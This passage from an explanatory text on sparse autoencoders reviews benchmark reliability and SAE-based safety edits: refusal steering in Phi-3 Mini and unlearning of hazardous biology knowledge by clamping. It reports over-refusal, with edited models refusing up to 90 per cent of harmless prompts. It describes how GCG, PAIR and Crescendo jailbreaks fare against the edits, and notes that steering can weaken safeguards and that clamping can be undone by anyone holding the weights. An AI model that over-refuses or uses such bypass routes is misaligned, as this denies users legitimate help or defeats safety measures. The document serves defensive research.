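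RAVEL also helps the SAE considerably by using labelled examples to choose which codes to copy. A high score means that some set of codes allows a clean edit, but the set may be large. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a supervised method that learns its own directions in the activations. The standard SAE in the next tests scores about 0.70, so the supervised directions allow cleaner edits than the SAE's codes on this task.

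### How much the scores vary between runs

Chanin (2026), who helped develop SAEBench, audited its tests of general quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, leaving out absorption and unlearning. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference in score is noise from the test itself. The SAE has 65,000 codes and comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

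From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level:

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

The factor 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. The table's thresholds for RAVEL isolation and for TPP with 10 codes come from this formula and his standard deviations.

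| Test | Average score | Variation between runs (%) | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 code | 0.763 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 code | 0.722 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 2.8 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.736 | 2.5 | 0.071 |
| SCR, 10 codes | 0.174 | 4.4 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 codes | 0.351 | 6.2 | 0.086 |
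| TPP, 10 codes | 0.025 | 39 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 codes | 0.345 | 2.8 | 0.039 |

TPP with ten codes is of little use for a single comparison, because an SAE would have to more than double its score before anyone could be confident of an improvement.

RAVEL's average score varies much less between runs than the cause and isolation scores it combines. If those two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the measured value is 0.001. A run that changes the target attribute more often must therefore preserve the others less often, by almost the same amount. Each run apparently trains a mask with a different balance between changing the target and preserving the other attributes. The average is useful for comparing SAEs, but a single run does not reliably show how much damage a particular edit will do.

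### Good reading scores with a broken decoder

Shuffling an SAE's decoder vectors is a control that shows which tests depend on the decoder. Chanin did this with a Gemma Scope SAE that has 16,000 codes. Each code still responds to the same text, but editing it now pushes the activations along another code's vector. He also built an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity. He ran some tests in a reduced form to save computing time, so the scores are not comparable with those in the previous table.

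| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 codes | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 codes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 codes | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 codes | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The shuffled SAE would be useless for editing, yet it scores as high as the original on three of the tests, including sae-probes, the most reliable of those audited. These three tests measure how well the codes can be read. As with Haufe and colleagues' filters and patterns, that doesn't determine what happens when someone edits the codes.

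RAVEL's score drops sharply when the decoder is shuffled, but the drop exaggerates the effect on the edit. Unlike SCR and TPP, SAEBench's version of RAVEL doesn't add back the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Shuffling the decoder therefore also ruins the model's answers to questions that the edit should not affect, which would explain why the score falls well below the 0.5 given for making no edit.

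Scores need to be compared with a realistic minimum, because even the random SAE reaches an accuracy of 0.74 in sparse probing. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing, automated descriptions and causal editing. But Chanin's own random SAE did much worse than the trained one, so the result may depend on how the baseline is randomised.

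### SAEs trained on known factors

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark he had developed with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It replaces the language model with a program that generates activations from 16,384 known factors:

activations = constant + sum over factors i of (strength of factor i × direction of factor i)

The directions are random and overlap, as they do under superposition. About two-thirds of the factors form trees in which a factor can occur only if its parent does, as "pig" requires "mammal". Some factors are common, but most are rare.

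Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations. Each had 4,096 codes, enough for only the most common quarter of the factors. He scored their true quality by pairing decoder vectors with factor directions one to one and averaging the pairs' absolute cosines. A perfect SAE scores 1, and the trained ones scored between 0.56 and 0.79. Even in the best SAE, a typical edit of length 1 moves the activations 0.79 along the intended direction and about 0.61 at right angles to it, where it may affect other factors.

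The next table shows how closely each test's ranking of the 35 SAEs matched their true quality ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Test | Few codes | More codes | Most codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

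Sparse probing ranked the SAEs reasonably well, but with 16 codes nearly all of them exceeded 99 per cent accuracy, so it couldn't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. TPP scores at the standard setting of ten codes were unrelated to SAE quality. They tracked quality better, at 0.42, on factors for which the SAEs were not expected to have codes, which is the opposite of what a useful test should do.

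Chanin also tested an artificial SAE that contained the true directions and activations, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR with ten codes, a setting where SCR otherwise looks acceptable. A likely reason is that SCR always removes the same number of codes. A perfect SAE represents the unwanted factor with one code, so SCR also removes nine unrelated codes, which can only do harm. An SAE that splits the factor over ten codes avoids this penalty. Removing 500 codes would do much more harm, which fits the strongly negative correlation.

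SCR also depended on details of the synthetic data. In three altered versions of the data, its correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each version had only five trained SAEs.

Chanin could not test RAVEL this way because RAVEL requires a language model that answers questions. RAVEL's scores are repeatable and change when the decoder is broken, but nobody has checked them against known factors.

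### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also tracked the scores of four SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction, sparse probing and RAVEL's disentanglement score all improved, but TPP fell for all four SAEs at settings that removed 50 or more codes. SCR with ten codes fell for two of them, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Taken at face value, the falling TPP and SCR scores would favour stopping training early.

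The four SAEs differed a great deal in design and sparsity. Developers more often compare small variations, so Chanin trained another four that differed in a single setting. They were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of codes so that the smaller groups can reconstruct the activations by themselves. He trained each variant from three seeds and split the variation in every score into three parts:

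share due to the variant = variance between variants / (variance between variants + variance between seeds + variance between checkpoints)

The variant would account for more than 20 per cent of a score's variation by chance less than once in a thousand cases. Only seven of 34 scores exceeded that threshold: four basic ones such as reconstruction error, sae-probes with one and with five codes, and RAVEL disentanglement. For RAVEL, the variant accounted for 25 per cent of the variation and the training seed for 26 per cent, so even on this score a method could look better because of a lucky seed.

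The scores also disagreed about which SAE was best. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. These figures are rough because each group had so few SAEs, but a correlation of 0.08 means that a developer could find support for almost any ranking by choosing the score.

This weakens some of SAEBench's conclusions. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on SCR, TPP, RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing, despite slightly worse reconstruction. They also found that widening other designs lowered SCR, which they attribute to feature splitting. RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing also support the Matryoshka advantage, and the designs differ enough for some scores to be informative. The SCR evidence that wider SAEs are worse for editing is much weaker.

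Most of the audit covers one language model, and three seeds are the fewest that can separate the sources of variation. The evidence against SCR and TPP is still strong because they failed on both real and synthetic activations.

### Judging a claimed improvement

Suppose a team runs each test once on an old SAE and once on a new one, and reports these gains:

| Test | Old SAE | New SAE | Gain | Minimum reliable difference |
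|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 codes | 0.174 | 0.200 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.730 | 0.054 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

The 15 per cent gain in SCR and the larger gain in RAVEL cause are both within the noise. The smallest of the three gains is reliable, but it shows only that these two SAEs differ. To show that the new training method is better, the team would have to train several SAEs with each method.

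A recent claim meets this higher standard. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the SAE's encoder with repeated rounds of inference, in which codes that explain the same evidence suppress one another. With 524,000 codes on Gemma-2-2B, this method, BeFOND, reached a RAVEL disentanglement score of 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best ordinary SAE trained on the same amount of data. These are averages over three training seeds for BeFOND and five for the ordinary SAE, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.004. BeFOND scored higher on both cause (0.800 compared with 0.719) and isolation (0.854 compared with 0.776).

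The gain of 0.079 is about twenty times the minimum reliable difference. Chanin's thresholds come from a different SAE and apply only roughly here, but the margin is large enough that this doesn't matter. The rise in both parts is more informative, because it means the edits had a larger effect on the target with less collateral change. BeFOND also recovered the known factors of SynthSAEBench more accurately than the other methods tested. These results support the claim that better-separated codes allow cleaner edits, but BeFOND changes both inference and learning, so other differences could contribute. It also needs more computation, and Chanin is one of its developers.

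### A measuring procedure for a planned edit

The audit was designed to compare SAEs, whereas a defender needs to know whether a specific edit will work. The scores can help a defender choose an SAE, but the defender still needs to test the edit directly.

1. Write down the factor to be changed and the factors that must stay the same, and collect labelled text for each.
2. Run sae-probes with one and five codes on the target factor itself. A general average over 113 tasks can hide a failure on the one that matters. A large gain from the extra codes suggests splitting.
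3. Run RAVEL, or build an equivalent test for the chosen factors, since SAEBench's version works only with Gemma-2-2B. Report cause and isolation separately. Leave out SCR and TPP.
4. Repeat each test with at least three random seeds, and preferably five. To compare training methods, also train at least three SAEs with each.
5. Apply the edit at the strength planned for the defence, and measure its target effect and collateral change in the model's own output.

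Repeated runs matter most for cause and isolation. With S runs per SAE, the minimum reliable difference becomes

t × s × √(2/S)

where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. For RAVEL cause, it falls from 0.075 with one run to about 0.043 with three and 0.028 with five. (Chanin gives smaller multipliers for three and five runs, but they don't follow from this formula.) Chanin advises against using cause and isolation to rank SAEs, because they are noisy. A defender still needs them, since the average cannot show whether an edit fails by doing too little or too much.

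For the direct test, two simple measures are enough:

target effect = share of prompts with the unwanted behaviour before the edit − share after it

collateral change = share of other answers that change after the edit − share that change when the unedited model answers twice

The last term removes changes that come only from random sampling. If the defence uses the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, the defender should also test the unedited reconstruction, as in the four-step check for images.

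The result is easier to interpret when the edit is compared with two others. The first is an edit of the same size along the decoder vector of a randomly chosen code, which tests whether the chosen code's meaning matters. FM-Defense's face experiment lacked this comparison. The second is an edit along the difference between average activations with and without the factor, which needs no SAE. In each case the defender should adjust the edit strengths until the target effects match.

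Detecting small differences in collateral change takes many prompts. If one edit spoils 2 per cent of harmless answers and another spoils 3 per cent, a defender who tests them on separate sets of prompts needs about 1,900 prompts per edit before the difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level. Testing both edits on the same prompts usually takes fewer.

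## Safety edits in language models: refusal and hazardous knowledge

A safety edit can raise a code to strengthen a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, or lower codes to suppress something, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have tried both on small language models, measuring the target effect and at least part of the collateral change.

### Raising a refusal code

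In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 codes on the output of the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers. Phi-3 Mini is a small Microsoft model that had already gone through extensive safety training. To find codes for refusal, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 codes that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal.

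They then held each of these codes at 12 while the model answered 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, some disguised as role play or hypothetical scenarios. Code 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of harmful prompts from 58 to 97 per cent, and they used it for their main experiments.

The next table gives results on the full Wild Guard test and on two tests of general ability, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). The system prompt in the second row tells the model to be responsible and to resist repeated attempts to bypass its safety instructions.

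| Defence | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Code 22373 held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Code 22373 held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Code 20528 held at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| Both codes held at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 26.0 | 8.3 |

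Setting code 22373 to 12 makes the model refuse almost every harmful prompt, but also two-thirds of the harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates shrinks from 52 percentage points to 28, so the edited model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts less well than the original. Code 20528 widens the gap to 60 points. O'Brien and colleagues chose code 22373 because it raised refusals of harmful prompts most. That criterion can favour codes that make the model refuse both kinds of prompt, so a defender should rank candidate codes by both refusal rates.

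Even editing code 20528 lowers MMLU accuracy by 11 points, whereas the system prompt lowers it by less than one. With the edit, the model refuses about as many harmless prompts as it does with the system prompt, and ten points more of the harmful ones.

The team found the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where ability also dropped very suddenly. Setting one refusal code to a strength of 2.5 reduced GSM8K accuracy from 79 to 61 per cent. Raising the strength to 3.0 cut accuracy to 7 per cent and increased refusals of harmful prompts by only another two points. A defender who sets the strength slightly too high can therefore destroy most of the model's ability to solve maths problems with almost no gain in safety.

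### Why unrelated abilities fell

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the edited model's answers to the general tests, so its lower scores came from wrong answers, not over-refusal. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other, so part of the loss may reflect a bias towards that letter rather than missing knowledge. Using the SAE's imperfect copy of the activations without any edit reduced MMLU accuracy by only 2.3 points and slightly improved GSM8K, so copying errors don't explain the drop either.

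O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal codes may be entangled with general abilities. In their control experiment, however, raising a code for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, lowered some test scores even further than raising the refusal code did. In one answer, the edited model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. If such different codes both do widespread damage, the cause may be how far they were raised rather than what they represent. The team had already held 52 codes at the same value while searching for refusal codes. Measuring MMLU for all of them would show whether any large increase in that layer has this effect.

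The choice of layer may have made things worse. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 because the SAE reconstructed it best, but Arad and colleagues found that codes in early layers usually give little control over the output. A refusal code in an early layer may need a stronger push, which disturbs all later layers.

Code 22373 is also active on harmless text. In another experiment, the team multiplied the code's natural activity instead of fixing its value, so the edit would do nothing where the code was inactive. MMLU accuracy still dropped sharply once the multiplier exceeded 500, so the code must have been slightly active on ordinary exam questions. This makes its activity an unreliable signal for when to edit.

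### Attacks on the edited model

GCG is an attack that adds to the prompt a string of tokens chosen to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". Raising both refusal codes to a fixed value of only 6 cut the attack's success rate from 54 to 3 per cent, while scores fell by 7 points on MMLU and by less than one on GSM8K. But O'Brien and colleagues computed the strings against the unedited model, so the attack was not adapted to the defence.

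The edit was much less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the reply. With code 22373 at 6, PAIR still succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent without the edit. Its success rate fell to 10 per cent only at a value of 12, where the model also loses nearly half its MMLU accuracy. The comparison with GCG isn't exact, because the GCG test used two codes and the PAIR test used one. Still, PAIR can adjust to the edited model's replies and needs no information about how the defence works, so it is closer to the attacks a deployed defence would face.

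A third attack, Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and moves towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. Its average success rate fell from 56 to 33 per cent with code 22373 at 12, and to 29 per cent with the system prompt alone. These figures are unreliable, because an appendix reports 71 per cent for what appears to be the same system prompt (its scores on the other safety tests are identical). O'Brien and colleagues take the discrepancy as a sign of how hard it is to use a language model as the judge.

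### Pushing biology codes below zero

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models unable to answer questions about hazardous biology. They used WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Because a model can get about a quarter of these right by guessing, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it, the older model.

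They chose the codes by comparing how often each one is active on two collections of text:

1. Run the SAE on hazardous biology texts and on ordinary Wikipedia articles.
2. Discard every code that is active on more than a set share of the Wikipedia tokens, such as 1 per cent.
3. Rank the remaining codes by how often they are active on the hazardous texts, and keep the top 10, 20 or 50.

The edit, known as clamping, changes a chosen code only when it is active:

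new value = −c if the old value is above 0, otherwise 0

One code in gemma-2b-it responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. It was active on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. Setting the code to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall when the code was set between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong answer.

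Other codes may carry the same information, which would explain why zeroing this one had no effect. SAeUron and SAEmnesia also pushed codes below zero to remove objects from pictures, often with visible damage.

The confident wrong answer also raises doubts about whether the edit removed any knowledge. A model that had lost the relevant knowledge should guess and be right in about 6 of the 24 orders. Here the edit made the model fail in 19 orders, leaving 5 correct, which looks like guessing, but the number of failures ranged from 2 to 24 across codes and questions. A model that fails in all 24 orders is avoiding the right answer and may still have the information needed to recognise it.

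Clamping ten or more codes made the newer gemma-2-2b-it fail a large share of the questions. Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with RMU, a method that retrains the model to have random activations on hazardous text and unchanged activations on other text. When the two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge, clamping lowered MMLU accuracy more than RMU did, but it harmed the model's prediction of ordinary web text less.

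Neither measure closely tests general biology, where damage is most likely. The MMLU questions covered US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but no general biology. A code for natural selection is active in any textbook on evolution, so clamping it could worsen the model's answers to a student's biology questions without affecting either score.

### Removal or disruption

Clamping might work without removing anything. The encoder would detect a biology question and trigger a push large enough to disrupt the model and spoil its answer. Farrell and colleagues tested this by still using the biology codes to detect such questions, but pushing along the decoder vector of a randomly chosen code instead.

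In gemma-2-2b-it, the random push removed much less knowledge than the original edit and did more damage to ordinary text, so the biology codes' own decoder vectors mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random push worked just as well. The defence for that model evidently needs codes that detect biology, but not codes that can edit it. A disentanglement score that measures only detection would then be a reasonable guide to the defence for that model.

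Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, deliberately separated detection from editing. Their Refusal Clamp monitors ten biology codes in gemma-2-2b. When any of them exceeds a small threshold, the clamp sets one other code, which an automatic description links to refusal, to −500. They also tested Clamp Prime, which works like Farrell and colleagues' edit but ignores very weak activity. The table shows the best setting they found for each method.

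| Method | WMDP-bio accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy, four subjects (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.82 |

The combined score, which they call alignment, first measures how much of the model's advantage over guessing survives on each test:

R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

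combined score = R on MMLU × (1 − R on WMDP-bio)

For Refusal Clamp, R is 0.06 on WMDP-bio and 0.89 on MMLU, which gives a score of 0.83 (Khoriaty and colleagues report 0.82). Its lead over RMU is tiny and arises because the score lets more complete forgetting offset lost general ability. RMU lost no MMLU accuracy, whereas Refusal Clamp lost 3.6 points. With 725 MMLU questions, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so these data can't show which method is better. Khoriaty and colleagues also point out that RMU was at a disadvantage because it learned what to preserve from Wikipedia articles, while they chose their codes by contrasting hazardous with harmless biology.

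Refusal Clamp seems more likely to disrupt the model than to remove its knowledge. If the label is right, a strongly negative refusal code should make the model less inclined to refuse, and there is no obvious reason it should make the model forget biology. A value of −500 may instead push the activations so far from normal that the model can't answer at all. In a small test with adversarial suffixes, the edited model did produce gibberish. Khoriaty and colleagues don't treat this as proof of robustness. The attack was probably too weak, since it also failed against RMU, which stronger attacks are known to defeat.

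Clamping leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit, so the method suits only models that users reach through a company's servers.

### Editing only when a detector fires

An edit that runs only when a detector flags the input is called a conditional edit. FIRE uses one for images with backdoor triggers. The benefit is easy to calculate:

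average collateral change = share of harmless inputs flagged × collateral change when edited

average target effect = share of harmful inputs flagged × target effect when edited

Clamping code 22373 at 12 raises refusals of harmless Wild Guard prompts by 62 percentage points. If the edit is applied only to prompts that a detector flags, and the detector flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the average increase falls to about 0.6 points. The code is still as mixed and the edit as crude, but the other 99 per cent of harmless prompts are unaffected.

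O'Brien and colleagues applied the edit only when a separate language model classified a prompt as unsafe. Refusals of harmful prompts rose by 27.6 points, compared with 37.7 when the edit was always on, and the researchers report a much smaller loss of general ability. The conditional edit kept only 73 per cent of the benefit because the classifier missed some harmful prompts. The classifier comes from the team that built Wild Guard, so it may well miss more prompts elsewhere.

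The average damage across all harmless prompts can be low because the detector flags few of them, but those it flags get the full damage from the edit. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and that the detector flags 73 of them and 1 per cent of the rest. The defence then edits 73 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones, so 93 per cent of the edited prompts are harmless. The harmless prompts it flags are likely to be ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

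A good detector also makes it less clear why the defender should edit codes, since the system could return a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt. If the classifier caught 73 per cent of harmful prompts and the model refused 58 per cent of the rest on its own, a fixed message would bring refusals to about 89 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the conditional edit. A fixed message would also not reduce general ability on prompts that the classifier passed, and users would get a clear refusal instead of gibberish. Editing makes more sense when the classifier is uncertain, which is when O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it. A mild edit could make the model more cautious about a borderline prompt and still let it answer.

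Attackers can also target the detector. A harmful prompt that evades it reaches the unedited model, and O'Brien and colleagues note that such classifiers have known weaknesses. Conditional editing therefore shifts much of the problem from editing features to detecting harmful prompts.

### Codes compared with plain directions

A defender who has labelled examples of a factor can skip the SAE and edit along the difference in means. This is the difference between the average activations on examples with the factor and on examples without it.

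Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced AxBench, the benchmark in which a language model rates steered text, in 2025. They concluded that even simple baselines steer better than SAEs, and that prompting beats both SAEs and LoRA, a light form of retraining that adds small trainable matrices to the model. Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 that much of the problem lay in the labels AxBench used for SAE codes. Language models had written these labels, which can be wrong about what a code does.

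They derived new labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They labelled a code "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. After discarding rare tags and any codes that had little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches from each site and used those codes to steer Gemma-2-9b-it.

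On several sites, the relabelled codes steered about as well as the LoRA reference and far better than SAEs had in the original study, but prompting still did best. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the text contained the intended concept, the codes did nearly as well as prompting. The remaining gap must therefore come mostly from collateral change, meaning worse fluency and worse instruction-following. For example, when they raised a code for alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned the user to drink responsibly. When they raised a code for China, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing.

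Some of the improvement may come from an easier test. The tags are simpler than the original descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each code, while the original study used one strength for all. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in production. Their results still show that a usable code can get a poor steering score because its label is wrong.

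AxBench mostly measures how well a method adds a topic to a text, which is quite different from a safety edit. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) makes a more relevant comparison on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests. The paper introduces an SAE whose codes can take negative values. An ordinary SAE needs separate codes for the two ends of a factor, such as male and female. If the encoder computes the values 3, −5, 1 and 0.5 and may keep two of them, a standard TopK SAE keeps 3 and 1. AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5, the two largest in absolute value, so one code can represent both ends of a factor, which in effect removes one cause of feature splitting.

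The next table gives the HarmBench safety score followed by MMLU accuracy, both in per cent. JumpReLU, the other ordinary design, keeps every value that exceeds a threshold.

| Model and layer | No edit | JumpReLU SAE | TopK SAE | AbsTopK SAE | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 79.1 / 75.0 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.5 / 75.7 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
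| Gemma2-2B, layer 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma2-2B, layer 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 48.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

AbsTopK beats both ordinary SAEs on both measures in every row. At layer 12 of Gemma, the three SAEs reach almost the same safety score, but the ordinary ones lose more than 3 points on MMLU and AbsTopK loses 0.9. This fits the claim that disentanglement reduces collateral change for the same target effect. However, AbsTopK also reconstructs the activations more accurately, which could account for part of the difference if the edit replaces the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

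The last column is evidence against the stronger version of the claim. A plain direction also beats both ordinary SAEs on both measures in every row, and it roughly ties with AbsTopK. The differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points on MMLU are too small to show that either is better. A defender with labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests would gain little here from training an SAE.

The losses are also far smaller than in Phi-3 Mini, where a comparable rise in refusals came with a drop of at least 10 points on MMLU. Zhu and colleagues edited layers near the middle of each network, which may have helped, but the models and safety tests differ too. Their table doesn't include refusals of harmless prompts, so an edit that made the model refuse too readily could still look good in it. The Phi-3 Mini experiments show that over-refusal can occur without any drop in MMLU score.

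### Splitting a direction into its parts

A plain direction can mix factors just as a code can. It contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, whether or not the defender had it in mind. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, cite an earlier experiment in which steering along a code for awareness of gender bias also increased age bias. They propose splitting a difference-in-means direction into parts:

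1. Collect activations for every token in the two sets of examples, such as unsafe and safe answers.
2. Match each activation from the first set with its nearest neighbour in the second, and subtract. Matching similar tokens cancels much of what the two have in common.
3. Train a very small SAE, with only 16 codes, on these differences. Each code's decoder vector is a candidate part.
4. Steer the model with each part, let a language model describe the effect, and discard parts that are irrelevant, inaccurately described or redundant.

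A direction for medical text in Qwen2.5-7B split into parts for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To test whether each part had a consistent effect, the team used it to steer the model on 128 unrelated instructions. A language model named the main concept steering had added to each answer, and the team computed the average similarity between those concepts, where 1 means identical.

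| Examples, model and layer | Whole direction | Average over parts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 |
| Medical, Llama3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 |
| Medical, Llama3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 |
| Unsafe, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 |
| Unsafe, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 |
| Unsafe, Llama3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 |
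| Unsafe, Llama3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 |

The parts were more consistent than the whole direction in seven of the eight cases. In the exception, the whole direction mostly represented cyberattacks, so there was less to separate. Some of the gain comes from discarding weak candidates in step 4. Randomly chosen differences that passed the same filter were also more consistent than the whole direction, though in most cases less consistent than the SAE's parts.

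The "unsafe" direction included parts for declining a request or calling it illegal, as well as parts for topics such as explosives and hacking. Subtracting the whole direction can therefore also weaken the model's tendency to decline. Suppose the direction consists of 0.8 units of harmful content and 0.6 units of declining, at right angles to each other. Subtracting it reduces harmful content by 0.8 and the tendency to decline by 0.6. If the defender first removes the declining part from the direction, using the same projection that removed trigger directions from image classifiers, the subtraction affects only the harmful content.

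Steering can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them. Hiramatsu and colleagues' removal experiment dealt with weakening them, so the benefit to a defender is inferred from their results. Removing one part from the earlier layer clearly changed both models' behaviour, while removing one from the later layer changed it much less. A high score on their consistency measure shows only that a part has the same main effect on different prompts. A part could score well and still lower accuracy on every prompt, as the refusal code did in Phi-3 Mini.

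## Predicting collateral change, and training sparse autoencoders to reduce it

O'Brien and colleagues found out how much damage editing their refusal code did only after making the edit and running the tests. A defender choosing among thousands or millions of codes would rather know beforehand which ones can be edited with little collateral change. Evan Duan's *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* examines whether measurements taken before any edit, including how much a code overlaps with others, can predict collateral change. If overlap does cause this change, training an SAE so that its codes overlap less might reduce it.

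### Measuring how cleanly a code edits

Duan took 300 codes from a ready-made SAE for each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each edit added the code's decoder vector once to the activations at the last token of a 48-token Wikipedia passage. Adding the vector always pushes the same way, whereas setting the code to a fixed value would have raised it in some passages and lowered it in others. Duan edited each code in passages where it was strongly active, passages where it was weakly active or inactive, and randomly chosen passages.

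One measure, stability, concerns the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. It asks whether the edit shifts them in the same direction in every passage:

stability = average over passages of |cos( change in logits, average change in logits )|

A value of 1 means that the edit always shifts the output along one line. The other measure uses a second SAE, attached one to four layers later, and counts how many of its codes the edit disturbs, out of a fixed set of frequently active ones:

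collateral per effect = average number of later codes that change by more than 0.05 / average size of the change in logits

The count includes both wanted and unwanted changes. Raising a code for Paris should raise later codes for France, but the score counts that as a side effect. Duan named no target factor for any code, so the measure shows how widely an edit spreads but can't separate the target effect from collateral change.

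### A first-order formula for the spread of an edit

Write h for the activations at the edited layer, d for the decoder vector, α for the strength of the edit, and φ_j(h) for the activity of later code j. The edit moves h to h + αd. If the edit is small, the change in φ_j is roughly its slope times the distance moved:

change in later code j = φ_j(h + αd) − φ_j(h) ≈ α × ( ∇φ_j(h) · d )

The gradient ∇φ_j(h) lists how strongly code j responds to a small change in each entry of h. Code j therefore changes unless d is perpendicular to this gradient. The gradient depends on h, so the same edit can affect the codes differently in different passages. Replacing φ_j with the logits gives the corresponding formula for the output.

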